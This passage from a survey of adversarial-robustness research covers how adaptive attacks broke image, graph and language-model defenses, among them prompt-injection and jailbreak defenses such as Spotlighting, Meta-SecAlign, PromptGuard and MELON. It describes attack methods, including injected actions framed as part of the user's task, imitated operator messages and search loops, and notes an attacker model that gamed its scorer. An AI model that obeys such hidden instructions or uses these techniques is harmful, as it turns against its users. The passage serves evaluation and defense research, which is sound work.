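Athalye and colleagues partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the most similar one that its image generator can produce. They first searched for misclassified digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defense would leave those digits unchanged, so the classifier would still get them wrong. But because the real version searches imperfectly, it often replaced them with slightly different images, which spoiled the attack. A second attack, which used a substitute for the defense on the backward pass, succeeded 45% of the time.

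Only the defense by Mądry and colleagues and a related form of adversarial training didn't mask gradients. The related defense had been tested by its inventors with a strong attack, so they claimed only 16% accuracy against changes of up to about four brightness levels per pixel, and the claim held up.

### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

These studies changed how researchers tested defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no defenses were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To see whether better testing had produced better defenses, they chose thirteen from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Three of the thirteen papers still lacked an explicit adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues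 showed that all thirteen defenses were weaker than their inventors had claimed, and they needed no new techniques to break them.

#### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All makes masking its explicit purpose. In each layer of the network it keeps the largest values, for example the top tenth, and sets all the others to zero. Imagine a layer of ten units that keeps only one. If the two highest values are 0.80 and 0.79, a tiny change to the picture can reverse their order. The winning unit then goes silent, another switches on, and the next layer receives a completely different input. The network's loss therefore stays flat over a minute range and then jumps, over and over, and its gradient contains no information about the jumps.

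The defense's inventors reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training, under the usual limit of 8 brightness levels of change per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard gradient attack for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack found some errors, but apparently by chance. They then plotted the loss around a few images and saw that it jumped abruptly. These jumps made a single gradient useless, but the average slope over a wider area might still guide an attack. So at each of 100 steps, they estimated that average from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary model and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives a network of this design more than 40%, so adding the defense removed nearly all the robustness that training provides.

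The original tests missed this for several reasons. The gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeated starts. The inventors knew that masking would hamper those attacks, so they also tried altered pictures made to fool an independently trained copy of the network. They called this the strongest attack available without gradients. But pictures made to fool one network often fail to fool another, even one of the same design. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The inventors had not tried any attack that queries the defended network itself and uses its outputs.

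#### A detector beaten with a normal picture's scores

The second case is a detector from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*. It relies on the idea that noise affects altered pictures more than normal ones. The network's lead on a picture is the score of the label it chooses minus the score of some other label. The detector adds random noise to the picture many times and computes:

drop = lead on the picture − average lead on the noisy copies

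If the drop is too large for any other label, the detector rejects the picture. The invented numbers below show how different attacks affect the calculation.

| Picture | Lead | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal picture | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Attack that makes the network as confident as possible | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Attack that makes the smallest possible change | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
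| Attack that copies a normal picture's scores | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Attacks that maximize confidence produce an abnormally large lead, so noise can reduce it a lot. Attacks that make the smallest possible change stop just past the point where the label flips, so a little noise flips it back. A detector with a threshold of 4 would catch both. The inventors also tried an adaptive attack that maximized confidence while averaging over the noise, as Athalye and colleagues had done against randomized defenses. This made the altered pictures less sensitive to noise, but the lead was still abnormally large, and the detector still caught most of them.

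Tramèr and colleagues looked for an altered picture that would seem normal in both respects. They took an ordinary photograph from another category, say a truck, and noted all ten of its scores. Then they altered a picture of a cat, within the permitted limit, to bring its scores as close as possible to the truck's:

minimize over x′: Σ_i (z_i(x′) − z_i(truck))²

The inventors had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and needed much more computation caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues added averaging over the noise to the same objective, both the classifier and the detector failed every time. The detector flagged fewer altered pictures than normal ones.

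The original adaptive test used the right technique but the wrong goal, maximum confidence. Attacks on undefended classifiers usually have this goal, but this detector used high confidence as one sign of an attack. Copying the values of a normal picture works more generally, because any statistic a detector computes from those values will also look normal. Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea against a defense that combines three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. On CIFAR-10, all of these work from features that a standard image network extracts first. Tramèr and colleagues made those features match the features of a picture from another category, and the attack succeeded every time.

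#### Attacks that were only nominally adaptive

Attackers broke some of the other defenses by persisting with ordinary methods. One defense used several networks trained to disagree with each other, and its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy against ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size cut that to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times and then adding a different kind of attack brought it to 0%.

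In other cases, the inventors aimed their own attack at the wrong target. One defense had a separate detector for each label, and only the detector for the label the classifier chose could reject a picture. The inventors' attack tried to fool whichever wrong label's detector was easiest to fool, even if the classifier had chosen another label. When Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one label at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Many inventors had also reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense, without asking what the new defense changed. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it.

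Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses for the variety of their ideas and reported on every one. Before publishing, they contacted the inventors of all thirteen, and twelve groups replied and confirmed the results. The defenses were broken to different degrees. Another version of the defense with a detector for each label was 37% accurate under attack, compared with the 55% its inventors had claimed, and the attackers thought a better attack was unlikely to lower that much further. That version was still less robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training.

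### The same pattern in graph models

A graph neural network classifies items by their links to other items, for example sorting research papers by topic according to which papers cite each other. An attacker adds or removes a few links. In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defenses in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and found that almost none of the inventors had tried an adaptive attack. The team attacked seven popular defenses, chosen in advance to cover the main types, and all seven were less robust than reported. Some did worse than a model with no defense.

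The most dramatic failure was SVD-GCN, a defense that keeps only the broad pattern of links and discards fine detail. Its inventors had noticed that one well-known attack mostly affected the fine detail. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed an attack that favors links which survive the filter, and it reduced accuracy to 9% with changes equal to 5% of the links. Their first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days and one on a simpler defense took half an hour, far less work than designing and publishing a defense.

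### Purification and automated attackers

Defenses that repair a picture before classifying it returned in the 2020s with better image generators. Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture and then uses a generator to remove the noise, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes as well. It combines the random choices of the resizing defense with the long calculation of PixelDefend, so it is easy to test with an attack that is too weak. Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that its apparent robustness collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and tests enough random draws, according to *AUTO-ART*, a survey of robustness testing (Talluri, 2026). Classifying several purified copies and taking a majority vote didn't prevent this. Another group independently reached the same conclusion.

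Talluri also reports that in 2025 Li and colleagues found masking in TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on normal pictures against accuracy on attacked ones. The masking appeared only under certain training settings, so TRADES can be overrated in one paper even if it is sound in another.

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own analysis. That is now only partly true. According to Talluri, a 2025 study by Carlini and others tested whether AI agents could break published defenses by themselves. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of those defenses, but only 13% of defenses in the code that researchers had released. An agent with a stronger model broke 54% and 21%. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate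 what they can do now. Even with a 21% success rate, inventors could use an agent to test a new defense before publishing it, and attackers could use one to try to break it afterwards.

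## Did defenses for language models repeat the mistake?

Most defenses for language models did repeat the mistake. By 2020 nearly all researchers who proposed image defenses ran some kind of adaptive test, but the habit faded when research turned to jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues report that researchers commonly tested a defense on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack with little computation and without adapting it to the defense. They consider this worse than the state of the field a decade earlier. Part of the reason is that a program that follows gradients can break most image defenses with little computation, while automated attacks on text were slow, needed a lot of computation and were often less effective than a skilled person.

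The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defenses. It attacked twelve defenses for language models. Three add protective text to the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four are detectors, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps:

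1. Propose one or more texts that might work.
2. Score each text by trying it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the method that produces new texts, and start again.

In a made-up example, an assistant reads its user's calendar, and an attacker has written one of the entries. The attacker wants the assistant to email the word "hello" to a stranger. The assistant ignores an entry that simply tells it to send the email, so that entry scores 1 out of 10. Another entry presents the email as part of the user's request. The assistant looks up the address before stopping, so this entry scores 5, and the next round starts from it.

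In the gradient form of the loop, a calculation proposes the changes. A word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so the program computes a direction in the numbers that represent words inside the model and jumps to the nearest real word, which may have quite a different effect. Nasr and colleagues call these attacks unreliable and used one on only a single defense. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted the best-known gradient method to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. Hofer and colleagues found that such methods work less well on larger and newer models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

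In the reinforcement-learning form, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favor attacks that score well. For each target, the model ran 32 separate sessions of five attempts in a row, and it received the response and the score after each attempt. It also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.

The search attack uses a language model without changing its weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated eight new versions from a selection of earlier attempts and their results. Another model rated the progress of each from 1 to 10, which gave the search more information than success or failure alone. The program kept a varied pool of the best attempts and could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.

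The fourth form uses people, who go through the same loop by trial and error.

Automated attackers can also learn to fool the scoring. Against one defense, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited language models' tendency to echo text, so the higher score was not evidence of a weakness in the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

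### Protective prompts

Spotlighting inserts markers that separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that request. Nasr and colleagues tested both on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and an attacker hides an instruction in something it reads. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios, while the search attack succeeded in more than 95%.

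In many successful attacks, hidden text presented the unwanted action as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the user's request does nothing to stop this, because the action still appears to serve that request.

The third defense, RPO, protects against jailbreaks by using wording that a gradient search tuned to block a collection of earlier attacks. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and the gradient attack on 96%.

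### Training on stored attacks

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to ignore instructions hidden in data. Each training example starts with an instruction and some text to apply it to. An instruction from another example is then inserted at a random place in the text, using one of several attack formats. The original model answers the two instructions separately, and training teaches the new model to prefer the answer to the real one. Because the attack formats do not change as the model learns, this is training on stored attacks rather than adversarial training.

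The Meta-SecAlign paper reported that attacks succeeded in 2% of cases on AgentDojo's static test, but the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues also reported results for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Meta-SecAlign started from. The training reduced the success rate of one standard static attack from 35% to 5%, but that of the search attack only from 100% to 96%. When the search succeeded, it typically needed 14 queries against Llama and 37 against Meta-SecAlign, so the training made the attacker's work harder by only about two dozen queries.

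StruQ, an earlier defense against prompt injection that also relies on training, failed in every case the team tried. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. Most of the successful attacks on these training-based defenses imitated messages from the system's operator.

These percentages are not a ranking of the defenses, because the attacks had different goals. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers had to extract a harmful answer and one on Meta-SecAlign had to trigger a specific action. The tests differ because Nasr and colleagues kept each defense's original kind of test where they could, which makes the comparison with the inventors' claims fairer.

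### Detectors

Three of the four detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers built on BERT and trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the search attack got past Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor in at least 90% of scenarios, and past PIGuard in 71%. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of real notes.

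The table compares the defenses with no defense on the AgentDojo scenarios. The attack columns give the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
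| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard's better result came at a high price, since the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Protect AI imposed the same cost for less protection. (Its attack figures leave out a few scenarios that the detector made impossible, so they are not strictly comparable.)

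The static attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a static test on this model would have given any defense a perfect score. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting, a difference of about 22 scenarios out of 80. Nasr and colleagues conclude that protective prompts add no robustness, which fits the Gemini figures better than these. They believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this, and they note that the search varies a lot between runs.

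They also see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. The results in the static column support this for PIGuard and partly for Protect AI, but PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the simple static attack.

### Five hundred human attackers

For the human attacks, the team ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. It had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, with several models and defenses. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked.

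The search attack also ran on 29 of the same scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people made independent attempts and the search ran only once per scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

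Some defenses didn't lower the participants' success rate per attempt on some models. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attempts succeeded without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard. Protect AI and Spotlighting also had higher rates than the undefended baseline on several models. The defenses probably didn't help the attackers. Differences in who attempted each challenge, or practice on similar ones, could explain the increase. But a strong defense should have outweighed such effects. MELON, one of the two defenses that rely on a secret, did so on some models. With it, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%.

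Other competitions suggest that people can succeed with less feedback. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that participants found working attacks without seeing the model's output. The team with the second-highest score had built prompt-injection detectors before and said that experience gave it an early advantage.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest held by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its answer to the user. Every model failed at times, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.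 Opus 4.5 still failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. The organizers had asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the rates describe the models alone.

They then reused successful attacks on other models. None of the attacks collected from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A model's score on a static attack set therefore depends heavily on which models the attacks were collected from. A strong model can get a perfect score against attacks collected from weak models even though a determined attacker would still succeed against it.

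The 13 models included Meta's SecAlign-70B. At least some of Meta-SecAlign's inventors went on to build and study stronger attacks. Two of them, Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, worked on RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Kurakin and colleagues report that RL-Hammer broke GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Zharmagambetov also helped write the report on the competition.

### Google's account of defending Gemini

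Google reached similar conclusions a few months before Nasr and colleagues published theirs, and several people worked on both studies. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants an agent to send out a user's private information, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the information or exactly what the user will ask, so a good attack must be a single text that works in many different conversations. The paper's success rates are the share of test conversations in which the best such text worked.

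Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses for Gemini 2.0 against three automated attack methods. They first used attacks developed against the undefended model, then adaptive attacks developed with each defense in place. The adaptive attacks did as well or better in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, the earlier attacks worked better, and the team suspects something like gradient masking. An evaluator who had run only the adaptive attacks would have overrated those defenses.

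The most effective defense was a warning not to reveal the user's private information, placed after the untrusted text. A similar explanation placed before the text was much less effective. But the warning could also stop an agent from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues think it may work only against simple attacks like those in their tests.

For Gemini 2.5, Google also trained the model itself. The team generated thousands of successful attacks on simulated conversations and produced a safe response to each. It then trained the model on the pairs, with further reinforcement learning. To check the result, the team first reused 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 gave a more mixed picture:

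| Attack and task | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model refines readable text, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Language model refines readable text, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Search over random-looking text, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Search over random-looking text, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The training nearly eliminated one kind of attack but hardly affected the other on the calendar task, which the training had not covered. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the reused attacks. Adding the warning reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had limited the same kind of attack to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this test seems to come from the warning.

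Google saw no general loss of ability from this training, but Shi and colleagues say that no company should rely on it alone. They recommend several layers of protection, in the model and in the software around it, so that attacks take more effort and are easier to notice.

### New defenses and tests in 2026

Some developers now build an adaptive attacker to evaluate their defenses. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, a 2026 paper on a training-based defense, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The practice is still uneven. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that WARD's developers hardened their web-agent defense against adaptive text attacks, while WebAgentGuard's developers tried one fixed instruction aimed at their guard and DeAction's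 developers did not consider tailored attacks.

An adaptive test can also be too narrow. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes irrelevant passages from a document before a model answers questions about it. The test attacker knows the filter's algorithm and settings and plants two malicious passages that match the document's topic. The model answered more accurately with MINE than with any other defense tested. This is better evidence than a static test provides, but it covers only one attack design. A second attack can succeed where the first failed, as Carlini and Wagner's second white-box attack did against a randomized image detector.

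Some retests find less dramatic collapses than those in the study by Nasr and colleagues. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of several defenses with the most successful adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The defenses may have been better or the attackers weaker, but the averages alone aren't enough to tell which.

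OpenAI has tried to improve training by improving the attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model at the same time as a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. When the defenders learned to stop one trick, the attacker had to find another. In smaller experiments, defenders trained this way were more robust than those trained against an attacker whose weights stayed fixed. Training the attacker against a single defender worked less well because the attacker often settled on a few tricks.

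OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks of one difficult kind, which imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. All the human attacks saved from the 2025 Gray Swan competition also failed against GPT-5.6, though by then they were a static set. In a more demanding test, GPT-Red created new attacks in the competition's scenarios, with repeated access to GPT-5.6, and fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. This is a strong result for a model without outside filters. But GPT-Red had also produced the training attacks, so the test could miss weaknesses that GPT-Red tends not to find. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

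Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how much the choice of attacker matters. Human attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time when reused on recent Gemini models, which suggested the problem might be nearly solved. The team then built a new attacker from 16 agents in eight pairs. The agents try different strategies, share notes, consult a ranking of the best attempts so far, and together make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

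When weaker Gemini models ran these agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios through the first 150 tries. When Argon ran them, the target Argon resisted in 87 scenarios through 150 tries and in 66 through all 320. Six other models, three from the Gemini family and three with public weights, each resisted in 1 to 10 scenarios through all 320 tries. The stronger attacker found promising approaches sooner and was better at making the unwanted action look necessary for the user's task.

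In these tests the attacker asked for random, mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a tutoring session. The tests measure whether a model can ignore instructions from the wrong source, not whether it avoids doing harm. A model might follow a harmless hidden instruction and still refuse a dangerous one, so the 34 failures do not mean an attacker could make Argon cause harm a third of the time.

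The main tests also left Google's external defenses off. In those tests, the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of 100 scenarios. In a separate trial with the defenses on, a weaker version of the attacker succeeded against the same model in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. The trial also allowed fewer tries and used more harmful goals, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the external defenses.

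### Checks outside the model

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the only defense that held against an adaptive attacker was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. The attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds, learning from each response, and eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, a leak of a known secret is unusually easy to check for. Code can't as easily tell an email the user wanted from one an attacker asked for.

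Progent, an open-source defense, addresses that harder problem by checking an agent's actions against a set of rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test of Progent and similar defenses against an attacker who knows the rules. If the defenses withstand a strong attack of this kind, that would be evidence of real progress over earlier ones, but if they fail, the field would be repeating its mistake. The paper treats the outcome as an open question.

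Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defenses, including one called CaMeL, that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Instructions hidden in that text come too late to change the plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve broken defenses therefore don't represent every approach available in 2025. However, planning first suits only some tasks. For example, an agent can't follow this approach strictly if its next action depends on what an email says.

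## What must a threat model say, and how much should the attacker know?

A threat model has to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge precisely enough for someone to test the defense against that attacker. The usual rule in security is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and lacks at most a small secret, such as a random key. Two of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, MELON and DataSentinel, relied on a secret, but both failed for reasons that had little to do with whether it leaked.

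### From a slogan to a testable claim

The attacker's goal is whatever counts as success. The owner of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not about harmless ones that an attacker gets blocked. Capabilities are what the attacker can change, by how much and how often. Knowledge covers the defense's design, the model's weights, the training data and whatever the system reveals in use.

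Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a security claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, the claim that a training method makes image classifiers "robust to backdoors" is false if read literally, because anyone who can edit the finished weights can put a backdoor in. But if the method's inventors can dismiss every successful attack as one they never meant to cover, no experiment can refute the claim. The table restates the claim in a testable form, with made-up numbers.

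| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Goal | The classifier labels any picture with the trigger "teapot" and labels other pictures as usual |
| Capabilities | The attacker can alter 1% of the training pictures and their labels, but not the training code or the finished weights |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the other training pictures and every detail of the defense, but not the random numbers drawn during training |
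| Budget | The attacker can train 1,000 practice models |
| Claim | At most 5% of pictures with the trigger get the label "teapot", and accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by at most one percentage point |

A backdoor that stays within these limits and works on 60% of pictures with the trigger would refute the claim. Without the condition on ordinary pictures, a defense could succeed by ruining the classifier.

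An attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the stated limits. Someone who altered 3% of the training pictures would not have broken this defense, although the result could matter a great deal to a company that gets 3% of its pictures from strangers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that claims to withstand total changes of up to 1.5, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. If every pixel in a 28 by 28 picture can change by 0.1, the total can reach 2.8, so showing that the defense fails under those conditions is useful research but not a break.

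This rule protects inventors from unfair criticism, but it also rewards narrow claims. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask that the threat model for a security defense describe a realistic attacker.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. A method is hard to hide because many people have to build and use it, and it is hard to change after a leak, while a key can be changed in seconds.

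Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, even where the attacker can only send queries. They accept that a defender may keep something secret if the defender can quickly replace it after a leak and an attacker can learn nothing about it by querying the system.

Fresh randomness passes both tests because, if a system draws new random numbers for every input, a leaked draw is already out of date. Randomness is therefore a legitimate secret, but not necessarily a strong defense, since attackers beat random resizing by averaging over many draws.

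A fixed hidden vector fails the second test. Suppose a defense always adds the same hidden vector to a classifier's scores. An attacker with a copy of the classifier computes scores of 2.0 and 5.0 for a picture, and the defended system returns 2.3 and 4.6. The attacker subtracts and finds the vector, (0.3, −0.4), after one query. If the defender chooses a new vector, the attacker can recover it just as quickly.

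A developer can also replace a hidden prompt easily, but the model reads it along with the attacker's text and may repeat it. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, PLeak, which searches for text that makes a model output its own instructions. A developer should therefore assume that a hidden prompt will leak.

A claim of robustness shouldn't depend on keeping the model's weights private, although doing so does make attacks harder. If the weights leak, replacing them means training another model. Even if they don't, every answer the model gives contains some information about them. An attacker may not even need the weights, because attacks developed on a copy trained on other data can also work on the original, as Carlini and Wagner found with one detector.

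### What a result at one level implies about the others

| Attacker | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Unaware | No idea that the defense exists |
| Black-box | The design of the defense, and answers to queries |
| Grey-box | Also some of the internals, such as the training data |
| White-box | Everything except secrets that pass both tests |

If each attacker also has everything that the weaker ones have, then:

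best success rate: unaware ≤ black-box ≤ grey-box ≤ white-box

A defense that withstands every white-box attack therefore also withstands the other three attackers, but one that stops every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box one. If an unaware attacker can break a defense, so can the other three.

These inequalities apply to the best possible attack at each level of attacker knowledge, but researchers only have the best attack they found. This is why adversarial images made for a different model could reduce the accuracy of thermometer encoding more than its inventors' own white-box attack did.

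Carlini and colleagues see no justification for a threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not making this purpose clear and discouraged researchers from citing the study to justify tests against unaware attackers.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses and found that labels such as "white-box" and "gray-box" were used inconsistently. One team used "white-box" for an attacker who knew a model's architecture and weights but not its training data, while another team called much the same attacker "gray-box". Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the labels and listing what the attacker knows about each component. A list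 also separates knowledge of the design from access to the system, which the labels tend to merge.

### MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent follows the hidden instruction regardless of what its user asked for. Their defense has three steps:

1. The agent works on the user's request as usual and proposes its next action.
2. In a second run, the agent gets the same retrieved material, but with a neutral request in place of the user's, such as to summarize the material and carry out any instructions in it.
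3. MELON compares the tool calls from the two runs and stops the agent if they are too similar.

Suppose a user asks for a list of tomorrow's meetings, and one calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email a stranger. If the agent tries to send that email both in a run with the user's request and in a run without it, the request can't be the reason.

In MELON's threat model, attackers can change what the agent retrieves but can't see the inputs or outputs of its underlying model. Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether attackers know about MELON. The researchers tested four fixed attacks and left out white-box ones because most agents run on commercial models with private weights. With MELON, the average attack success rate across test cases was 0.24% on GPT-4o and 1.27% on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 16.06% and 28.50% without a defense.

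Of 66 examined attacks that got past MELON, 48 achieved the attacker's goal through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so a precise claim about its security would cover only attackers whose goal requires a tool call.

Nasr and colleagues then varied what the attacker knew. The table gives the share of scenarios or test cases in which attacks on MELON with Llama 3.3 70B succeeded.

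| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four fixed attacks, average (Zhu and colleagues) | 1.27% |
| One fixed attack (Nasr and colleagues) | 23% |
| Search, without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Search, with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

The two results for fixed attacks come from different selections of scenarios, which may explain part of the gap between them. The search without knowledge of MELON still used the defended agent's responses as feedback, so it was not a fixed attack. By chance, it found texts that triggered the unwanted action in the normal run but not in the second one. With knowledge of the design, the search quickly began to target this difference, using instructions that apply only while the agent is working on the user's real task. The search defeated MELON in most scenarios with feedback alone, and in most of the rest when it also had knowledge of the design.

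MELON's secret is the neutral request, which is easy to replace. Zhu and colleagues tried five versions and got similar results. But hiding the neutral request wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker only needs to know that the second run lacks the user's request.

Zhu and colleagues call the defense "provable". Their proof concerns a version with n different neutral requests, which flags an attack if the average similarity between the runs exceeds a threshold θ. If μ is the expected similarity under attack, and μ is above θ, then:

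chance of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, this is about 0.03%. The formula assumes the comparisons are independent and μ stays above θ. But μ depends on the attack, and an adaptive attacker tries to push it below θ. An instruction that applies only to the user's real task can do this for all the neutral requests at once.

The search attack had more access than MELON's threat model allows, because it saw the agent's outputs. An attacker could avoid needing that access by running Llama and MELON on their own computer, finding a text that works there and planting only that text. They would have to guess roughly what the user will ask, but that is often easy. The extra access would be a stronger objection for a model that nobody outside the company can run or query.

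### DataSentinel

DataSentinel's threat model assumes a much stronger attacker. The defense builds on known-answer detection, which tells a detector model to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows. If that text contains a hidden instruction, the detector may follow it and fail to repeat the key, which reveals the attack. Liu and colleagues trained a detector to be especially likely to follow hidden instructions, and they recomputed the attacks during training.

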